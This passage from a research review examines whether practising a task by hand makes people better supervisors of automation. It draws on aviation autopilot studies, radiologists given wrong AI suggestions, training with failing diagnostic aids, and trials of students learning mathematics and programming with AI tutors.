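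The tasks differed in several ways. Wickens and Kessel point out that the failures in the landing experiments pushed the aircraft off its path, whereas theirs changed how the system responded to the controls. Landing an aircraft is also much more work than following a dot. The pilots' workload was highest when they flew by hand, but when Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and being in control, being in control had the dominant effect.

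Later writers tried to say when each result should hold. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) describes a model by Curry and Ephrath in which monitors are faster if steering demands a lot of attention to the displays, if the person steering is slow to adapt, or if signs of the failure are faint against normal variation. William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them. Gawron finds this plausible, and it fits both sets of results.

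The disagreement matters less for training than it seems to, because all 15 pilots had learned to fly by hand long before the experiment. Their results are evidence about whether a trained pilot should fly or watch during a difficult landing, but they don't show whether someone who had never flown would have monitored equally well. Of these experiments, only the one in which students switched roles tested how earlier practice affects later monitoring.

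In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 professional pilots flew a light twin-engined aircraft in a simulator. In some flights one engine gradually lost power, and in others ice built up and made the nose rise. Each pilot faced each problem twice, once flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or with the autopilot. With the autopilot on, most of them spotted it on an engine gauge, and the researchers suggest that the pilots had more attention to spare for the instruments. The ice had no obvious effect on the displays. Pilots took an average of 70 seconds to notice it when flying by hand and 78 seconds with the autopilot, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. With the autopilot on, eight of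 the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall.

Two pilots also noticed the ice that late while flying by hand. They seem to have corrected for the rising nose without realising it, much as the 1977 theory would predict. When the autopilot was flying, it moved the control column, and pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds sooner on average than those who didn't. An airline could get some of the benefit of flying by hand by telling pilots to keep their hands on the controls, at least in aircraft whose controls move with the autopilot.

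### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Noticing that a cursor has become sluggish is very different from noticing that an AI system has misread a scan, because a radiologist can't nudge a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and see how it responds. If experience reading scans helps radiologists catch the system's errors, it must help in some other way, such as by giving them a better memory of what normal and abnormal tissue look like.

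In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggestion from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The experimenters had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

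| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the groups performed almost the same, so an employer who saw only those results could not tell the beginners from the experts. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced readers then gave the wrong answer more than half the time. These readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

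Moderately experienced readers scored only five percentage points higher than inexperienced ones, but they were less influenced by suggestions that were too alarming. On the researchers' measure of this bias, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

These drops are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the AI system was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. The readers also never rated the mammograms without help, so some of the drop may have come from harder cases.

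A later experiment in England used a commercial AI tool and compared each reader with and without it, which removes the doubts about the simulated system and the missing unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with the tool. The researchers chose cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60, an even larger share than in the 2023 experiment. Fourteen of the 28 were cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these (about ten) unaided and 39% (five or six) with the tool. All the readers used the tool in the second round, but any memory of the cases should have helped them.

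The same readers handled false alarms better. On 14 harmless cases that the tool flagged, they correctly cleared 21% without the tool and 39% with it. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the published study, quotes the researchers advising vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms.

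That advice may suit experienced readers better than beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

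The three groups read these scans about equally well without the machine's help, but they differed greatly in how easily a false alarm swayed them. A short test of unaided skill might therefore not identify the people who will defer to a machine when it is wrong. Each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn or trusting person could have changed the results considerably.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared student and qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and found a smaller gap in the same direction. Wrong AI feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6% and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The qualified radiographers also trusted AI less, which makes the gap less clear evidence that experience improves monitoring. Someone who distrusts every suggestion will resist the wrong ones without being any better at telling them from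 the right ones.

Recognising the right answer also does not guarantee that a person will act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents on breast images accompanied by wrong AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had read the image correctly and chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI.

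Experienced readers generally seem to resist wrong suggestions better than beginners, but the difference ranges from large to almost none. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI, the way Kessel and Wickens assigned students to steer or watch. Experienced readers differ from beginners in age, confidence and professional standing as well as in how many scans they have read. The evidence that doing the task improves supervision is therefore much weaker for medical judgement than for steering a cursor.

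### Practising with automation that fails

If experience alone gives such uneven protection, trainees might do better to practise catching the automation's mistakes. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tried this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could fail by raising no alarm or by naming the wrong fault. Operators could check it by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

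Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they learned to use a diagnostic aid, which the experimenters warned them might fail. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during this training, and the experimenters told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults. The other half saw the aid work perfectly.

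The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group also checked the system more often while all seemed well, requesting information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the first group.

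When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap almost disappeared (22% against 18%). The warned group had apparently learned from one real miss most of what the others had learned in training. A trainer can provide that lesson safely in a simulator, whereas the first silent failure in a real plant or cockpit may cause an accident.

On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to doubt it when it raised no alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses and did no better than the others.

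In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had instead given trainees wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they didn't keep a closer watch on the system when the aid was silent. Trainees seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A training programme would therefore have to include each important kind of failure, which is difficult with an AI system that can fail in ways nobody has catalogued.

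More checking did go with fewer mistakes. The students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who followed the aid's advice and ordered the wrong repair had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Exposure to failures can lead people to check, but they also have to understand what they find, and that probably depends on skill at the task itself.

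The Berlin experiment can't show how much of that skill the students needed, because all of them had practised finding faults by hand first. It compared manual practice plus failures with manual practice plus a warning. No group learned only from failures, so the results don't support replacing manual practice with exposure to failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

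Changing the aid's design may do some of what training can't. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. One version of the aid diagnosed the problem by itself, while the other gave the same advice only after the student had entered readings from the affected systems. Students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed both aids, the students who had entered readings looked for faults in a more structured way.

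## Experiments on when pilots should meet the autopilot

The students in the Berlin experiment learned to find faults by hand before they used the diagnostic aid. Pilots, too, usually learn to fly by hand before they use an autopilot. Some instructors want students to master hand flying first, while others would teach automation early because airline pilots use it on every flight. Both groups would still teach hand flying, so they disagree mostly about when to introduce the autopilot and how much training time to give it.

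### The argument for mastering hand flying first

For *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven trainee pilots and four instructors, most of them students or recent graduates of an aviation university. Six of the seven trainees said they disconnect the automation and fly by hand when they have trouble with it. This is safe only if they can fly well by hand at that moment, perhaps in cloud while a controller is talking to them. A student who had relied on the autopilot since the first few lessons would still be a beginner at flying by hand.

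Hand flying may also make people better at supervising, as the FAA assumes and the cursor-tracking experiments suggest.

The instructors whom Bender and colleagues interviewed spend most of their teaching time on manual flying. They tell students to use automation only in straight and level flight and not to rely on it in bad weather. Their order of priorities is "aviate, navigate, communicate, and automate". They worry most that students will become complacent and think they can sit back and relax when the autopilot is on.

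Beginners also have little attention to spare. In *Effect of integrated method of flight instruction on student pilot performance*, Sweeney, Welch and colleagues (2024) taught some participants to fly by the view outside alone and others by both the view and the instruments. The first group had a better grasp of their situation and reacted faster to an aircraft on a collision course. The researchers concluded that the very start of training may be too early to introduce instruments. They didn't test an autopilot, but it would give a beginner even more to look at inside the cockpit.

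### The argument for teaching automation early

A new airline pilot has a few weeks to learn a jet, the airline's procedures, teamwork with another pilot and the automation. *Sharing the burden of flight deck automation training* (Rigner and Dekker, 2000) argues that this leaves little room to learn how the pilot's role changes when the aircraft flies itself. It proposes moving some of the automation training into earlier stages of pilot training, with airlines specifying what those stages should cover.

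*Not Teaching Autopilot Should Be a Crime*, an opinion column in AIN, describes what can happen when flight students aren't taught to use the autopilot. A graduate of one of the largest flight academies in the United States said it doesn't let students use the autopilot, even for advanced qualifications. The graduate then struggled in training at a regional airline. The columnist imagines putting such a pilot in a jet simulator and changing the runway shortly before landing. The pilot has to reprogram an unfamiliar flight management computer while approaching the airport at a speed they have never had to handle.

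One graduate's experience can't show how common this is, but the trainees interviewed had similar complaints. Some had received no formal automation lessons, or inconsistent ones, and felt overwhelmed when programming the computer while talking to air traffic control. Instructors' estimates of the time they spent on automation in the instrument course ranged from 5 to 10 hours, and they left students to learn much of it on their own. All eleven people interviewed were male volunteers, so other flight schools may teach automation better or worse.

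The best argument for teaching automation early is that supervising it is a separate skill. A pilot can hold an altitude well by hand and still not know which mode the autopilot will enter next. The AIN column quotes Steve Green, a pilot and safety expert: "You can't monitor it if you don't understand it."

### Automation lessons in a light aircraft

By the early 2000s, many light training aircraft had a satellite navigation computer, an autopilot and a flight director. This equipment looked quite different from an airliner's but worked on similar principles. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, wanted to know whether lessons on this cheaper equipment would help pilots use an airliner's systems.

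For *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, Casner (2003) recruited 16 pilots who held commercial licences and instrument qualifications and averaged 1,106 flying hours. He divided them at random into two groups of eight. One group took five flights in a light aircraft, reading a textbook chapter before each. On the first three flights they programmed routes and approaches into the navigation computer. On the fourth they used the autopilot to hold headings, climb, descend and join a course, and the fifth was a check of everything they had learned. The other group had no automation lessons before the test.

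All 16 pilots then attempted tasks on a computer simulation of a jet airliner's automation, which none of them had been trained to use. They had no manual, and the experimenter marked a task as failed if the pilot needed any help, even a gesture. The pilots who had taken automation lessons completed 77% of the tasks, and the others completed 54%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand.

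The 54% needs explaining, because these pilots had never learned to use such a system. Casner suspected "label following", in which a person looking for the index page, for example, can press a button marked INDEX without understanding anything about the computer. He therefore separated the tasks that had a helpful label from those that didn't. The untrained pilots did well on the labelled tasks and poorly on the rest, whereas the trained pilots did about equally well on both. The trained pilots also beat the untrained pilots on the labelled tasks, so they had learned something from the lessons that they could not have got from the labels alone.

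The trained pilots did much better both at simple look-ups, such as checking whether the navigation database was in date (88% against 25%), and at a task that required understanding how the automation works. Suppose a controller takes an aircraft off its route and later tells the pilot to rejoin it. The pilot sets a heading towards the route, selects the leg to join, and arms the navigation mode. The autopilot keeps flying the heading until it reaches the route, then turns to follow it. A pilot who doesn't know the difference between an armed mode and an active one may forget to arm the navigation mode, and the aircraft will fly straight across the route. Trained pilots succeeded at this task 75% of the time and untrained pilots 25%. When they only had to fly a heading, both groups scored 75%.

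Casner had taught the trained group to ask two questions whenever a route changed: where am I going, and how am I going to get there? One pilot struggled with the rejoining task for about half a minute, said the questions aloud and then solved it. The lessons helped much less with functions that the light aircraft lacked, such as entering the starting position in the jet's computer. About half the pilots also stumbled on a descent procedure that was almost identical to one most had mastered in the light aircraft, though they could generally finish it once they knew the first step.

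The results do not support the idea that pilots will learn automation without lessons, just by flying more. The correlation between total flying hours and test scores was 0.15 among the untrained pilots and −0.36 among the trained ones. With eight pilots in each group, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

The lessons also don't have to take much of an instructor's time. In a second experiment with 16 other pilots, those who read the textbook on their own completed 98% of the tasks on the training flights, compared with 91% for those who had a one-to-one lesson before each flight.

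The test was far from ordinary airline work, though. Casner froze the simulation whenever he had to help a pilot, and the pilots had to operate the automation correctly but didn't have to notice when it went wrong. The comparison group had no lessons and might have caught up after a few days of airline training, in which case early lessons would save some time but not produce better supervisors. Every participant could already fly on instruments, so the experiment supports adding automation before the airline course, but not before hand flying.

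### Using the autopilot in the first jet session

In *Using the Autopilot during Initial Jet Transition Training*, Joshua Steigerwald and John Steigerwald compared two ways of starting jet training. They argue that students new to a jet cockpit can't take in what the instructor is telling them if they also have to fly by hand, because they already face some 450 switches, gauges and knobs in an aircraft much faster than any they have flown.

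The 43 participants were university students with an average of 283 flying hours, and none had been in an airliner cockpit or simulator before. Each had one four-hour session on a simulator of the CRJ-700 regional jet, with the same instructor and content. Nineteen flew by hand throughout. The other 24 switched the autopilot on at 600 feet after take-off and off at 400 feet before landing. Five days later everyone took a 40-question test on speeds, power settings, checklists, radio procedures and approaches.

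The students who had used the autopilot scored 95 on average and those who had flown by hand scored 86. If the scores are percentages, the difference is between three and four questions out of 40.

The autopilot acted here as scaffolding, but the Steigerwalds didn't test how well either group could fly the jet by hand, then or later. The students who flew by hand may have gained some handling skill in exchange for the three or four questions, and the Steigerwalds recommend testing hand flying in later sessions. Their conference poster gives few details and doesn't report random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

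In a voluntary survey, 88% of the autopilot group thought it had helped them learn better than flying by hand would have. But they had not tried the alternative, and students can easily think a lesson is effective because it was comfortable.

### Moving from digital displays to conventional instruments

An autopilot moves the controls, and modern displays take over some of a pilot's mental work. On a conventional panel, speed, height, heading and other readings appear on separate dials, and the pilot has to combine them into a picture of what the aircraft is doing. A digital display puts most of these readings on one screen, often with a moving map. Students who start on such a display may never learn to form that picture themselves, which would be a case of never-skilling.

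Beginners can learn to fly in aircraft with digital displays. *Ab Initio Training in the Glass Cockpit Era* (Craig, Bertrand and colleagues, 2005) describes a project that took beginners through both visual and instrument training in such aircraft. In *Digital Training to Analog Flying* (2011), Whitehurst and Rantz cite it as evidence that these students can meet or exceed the usual training standards. Whitehurst and Rantz wanted to know what happens when the students later fly with older instruments, which were still common in both light aircraft and airliners.

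Instructors at one college reported that 95% of their students who had trained on digital displays had trouble keeping track of their situation when they moved to conventional instruments. The trouble was slight and brief for 34% of the students, moderate for 33% and significant for 21%, while 7% were still struggling at the end of that phase of training. The remaining 5% had used conventional instruments before. These figures are instructors' impressions, and there was no comparison group of students who had moved from conventional instruments to digital displays.

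*Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation* (Whitehurst and Rantz, 2011) describes an experiment with six students who had completed an instrument course. Each flew four flights on a desktop trainer with digital displays. Three, chosen at random, then flew four more with conventional instruments, while the other three flew four more with digital displays. The software simulated versions of the same light aircraft, so little changed except the instruments. The researchers counted how often each student strayed outside the limits for the official instrument flying test.

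The students on conventional instruments made more errors. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference was about 2.7 errors per flight between take-off and the approach, and another 2.2 on the approach. Whitehurst and Rantz found both differences statistically significant, but their analysis treated the 24 later flights as if 24 different people had flown them. One weak student in a group of three could account for much of the gap. Whitehurst and Rantz called the experiment a pilot study and asked for a larger one.

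Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Most people do worse on equipment they have never used, so students trained on dials might have done just as badly on a digital display. To show that starting on digital displays leaves a gap in the underlying skill, the study would have needed a group that switched from dials to digital displays, and enough flights to see whether either group caught up.

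Whatever the explanation, the practical problem remains. The AIN columnist points out that many airliners have avionics generations older than those in new training aircraft, so graduates go from better displays to worse ones. A student who starts with automation can therefore learn on a different kind from the one they will use in an airliner. The columnist suggests a desktop simulator of the older equipment, which a school could set up for less than $2,500.

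### Sixteen airline pilots without their usual aids

The best evidence on which skills last comes from experienced pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew with a second pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, never pointed out mistakes.

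To test control and instrument scanning, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route by hand, first with the flight director's cue and then, in other runs, without it. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without the cue or the autopilot, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes. The table gives the share of assignments on which the pilots made a significant error. A speed error was significant if it exceeded 10 knots, and an altitude error if it exceeded 300 feet.

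| Phase and error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: left or right of path | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: above or below path | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not tested | 0% | 0% |
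| Abandoned landing: course | not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Abandoned landing: speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Abandoned landing: altitude | not tested | 0% | 6% |

Most of these rates are low, given that the pilots hardly ever fly this way. The exception is speed control after an abandoned landing, when the crew has to add power, climb, turn and reconfigure the aircraft within a minute or so. (The paper's text gives the higher rate for the runs with the flight director, but its table shows the reverse.) Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as a little rusty.

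The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight management computer. All had learned to do this early in their careers and none still practised it. They could still operate the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. They made more errors afterwards, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, four never set the final approach course, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

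The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the crew.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

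Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but many didn't compare the suspect instrument with a working one a few feet away. When the airspeed reading was false, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures at their airline did no better, possibly because they practised the same few familiar ones.

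### Where the pilots' thoughts went

About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. This mind-wandering was not reliably linked to errors in speed, altitude or course when they were following the programmed route.

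Pilots who more often thought about things other than the flight made more mistakes when they navigated without the computer. The correlation was 0.56, or roughly 30% of the variance. The correlation with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure was 0.76.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and gradually lose them if they think about other things. If so, attentive monitoring would be practice. But the researchers measured thoughts and errors in the same few hours and had no record of how well the pilots had navigated ten years earlier. Pilots who were weak navigators to begin with may also find it hardest to stay interested. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind-wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

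The contrast between control and navigation is better supported, because it agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that Casner and colleagues describe. Pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their physical control had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

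### What to teach by hand and what to teach with the autopilot on

Pilots seem to need thorough early practice in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments by hand. Those who learned these skills well keep most of them for years with little practice. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume this early mastery and may not hold for future pilots if schools teach the skills less thoroughly. The low error rates in the first table are therefore a poor reason for an airline to shorten hand-flying lessons, because such lessons probably produced those rates.

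Students also need to learn navigation and fault diagnosis without the computer. They then need to practice these skills throughout their careers, because the 747 pilots had learned them this way early on and still struggled. Some of this practice can take place on a desktop simulator, since the difficult part is thinking rather than moving the controls.

Many students would benefit from learning earlier how to program the computer, understand its modes and judge when to use the autopilot. Casner found a large difference after five flights in pilots who hadn't picked up these skills in hundreds of hours of flying. Instrument training in a light aircraft seems a sensible place to teach them, once students can hold a height and a heading without giving it all their attention. The autopilot may again be useful for a few hours in a first jet session, provided the instructor then turns it off.

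That sequence is pieced together from separate studies, none of which tested it as a whole. None of them trained one group of beginners by hand first and another with automation from the start, then compared their flying and their supervision. Nearly all the participants in the automation experiments could already fly by hand, and the 747 pilots had all learned in the traditional order. The studies also measured different outcomes. Casner measured how well pilots operated a computer, the Steigerwalds measured knowledge, and Whitehurst and Rantz counted flying errors.

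A fair test would randomly assign beginners to one order or the other, give both groups the same total hours, and follow them into airline work. Months later, researchers would test them on flying without aids and on catching an autopilot's mistakes. Each order might well lead to better scores on one of the two tests, and airlines would then have to decide how much hand-flying skill to give up for better monitoring, or the reverse.

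## Students who practise with AI help

The Steigerwalds let students use an autopilot in their first jet session but didn't test how well they later flew without it. Researchers studying AI help in schools and universities usually do run that kind of test. If students who practised with AI can do more on their own afterwards, the help worked as scaffolding. If they can do less than students who practised without it, the AI probably did the part of the exercise they would have learned from.

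### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school spent four 90-minute sessions practising mathematics they had already covered in class. One group could use GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, which would give them answers. Another group had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead. The control group worked from the textbook without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

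| Group | Practice problems solved, against control | Exam score, against control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (answers) | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% more | No detectable difference |

These are relative differences. If a typical control student had solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the exam, a typical GPT Base student would have solved about 15 and scored about 50. A typical GPT Tutor student would have solved about 23 and scored about 60. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both AI groups were learning more than the control group.

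Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their prompts, the written instructions the model receives before a student types anything. Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor* explains that the GPT Tutor prompts told the model to help students find the answer themselves without giving it away. Teachers also contributed to the prompts. A school could therefore build something similar without training a new model.

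*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" and that those who managed to do so did worse on their own. A student who copies a solution doesn't have to choose a method, carry it out or find mistakes in it. A student given a hint still has to do most of that, which would explain why the hints removed most of the harm.

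But a hint often reveals which method to use, and in an exam students have to work that out alone. This may be why GPT Tutor students solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but learned no more from them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers controlled which chatbot students had but not how much of the thinking the students did. It also can't separate the effect of withholding answers from that of the teachers' contributions. Fan adds that failing to detect a loss in the hint group doesn't prove there was none.

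An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some of them with off-the-shelf AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without it, and still had an advantage a week later. The Turkish students had already had the lesson and needed practice, which a chatbot could do for them. The undergraduates were new to their topic, so a good explanation probably helped them more.

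### Tutors in ordinary classes

Three large trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses, and their results ranged from a clear gain to a clear loss.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. These classes used its Guided Learning mode, which replies mostly with questions. Teachers introduced each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end. In between, pairs of students shared a device, one typing while the other took notes and helped to think.

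*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended short daily remedial sessions in small groups, led by a specialist or a teacher. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. Pupils in the other grades continued their usual sessions, which included some other practice software at 14 of the 18 schools.

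The third trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gave some students an AI tutor built into their course. (This is not the Liu whose trials Fan collects.)

| Trial | Who led the sessions | What students did | Final measure | Effect (standard deviations) |
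|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Class teachers | Used Gemini for about 15 hours on average | Mathematics test run by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Specialists or teachers | Typically sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days | District's regular mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | No one; the tutor came with an instructor's course | Took part much less on the course website (−0.90) | Final course grades | −0.37 |

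The tests in Sierra Leone and Tennessee were separate from the AI lessons, so they were probably good measures of unaided skill. Course grades are harder to interpret because they can include homework that students did with AI. In courses that give credit for taking part online, a drop in participation would also lower grades, even if students had learned just as much.

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Going by the published estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35, while seventh-graders did slightly worse than their control group. The tutor teaches by asking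 questions, which may be of little use to students who can't answer them. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, computer skills and reading ability also matter, though the benefit did not vary reliably with students' reading scores.

The Tennessee pupils gained about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of them tried the tutor at least once, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils didn't use it more. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

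### Why the results point in opposite directions

The effect of an AI tutor probably depends a lot on what students would otherwise have been doing. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the tutor took up half of the lessons in classes where a teacher still directed the work. In Tennessee it replaced other remedial practice, much of it on similar software, so there was less to gain. At the US university, students with the tutor took less part in their existing course activities, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor caused this without improving their performance. If those activities taught more than the tutor did, students would have learned less even if the tutor never gave a wrong answer.

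It also matters who decides when students use the tool. The Sierra Leonean teachers planned the AI work as part of the lesson and told students how to begin. In Tennessee an adult ran the session, but each pupil decided whether to ask for help. An instructor's planning may also explain why another university trial had the opposite result to Liu's. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools and activities that instructors had designed for their own classes. Students in those classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on assessments that ruled out AI use, typically proctored paper exams. The confidence interval, from 0.06 to 0.59, is about as wide as the one in Sierra Leone.

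These explanations fit the results, but none of the trials tested them. The trials used different tutors, their students differed in age, country and subject, and one of the four measured grades instead of test scores. To show that a teacher's planning makes the difference, researchers would have to give the same tutor to two sets of similar classes and have teachers plan its use in only one set.

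### Years of practice, then a contest without AI

Most of these trials lasted weeks or months, but a profession needs to know what happens after years of practice with AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve difficult puzzles. Many of them practise on Codeforces, an open website that records every attempt and rates users by their contest results. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Some had reached the finals of two competitions, one for university teams and one for school students, where contestants work in person under supervision and cannot use AI.

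Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from three patterns: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution will often succeed straight away, but if it fails, they may struggle to fix code they didn't write. Yao combined the three into one score for how much a user's practice looked AI-assisted.

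Among users who hadn't reached either final, those with higher scores improved less. The average rating gain was about 300 points, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller. Among the finalists, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The results were different in the university finals. Among contestants who had started competitive programming after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI. Relative to contestants who had started before 2019, a shift larger by one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, against an average of 4.8.

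Yao explains both results with a simple model of skill:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

Here z is unaided skill, e is the learner's own effort and a is the amount of AI use. AI makes effort more productive but produces no skill without it. Two people with the same AI-like record can therefore have very different levels of skill, depending on whether they did any of the thinking. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds, which also bar AI, keep out people who let AI do their practice. The finalists who use a lot of AI would then mostly be people who use it to practise harder.

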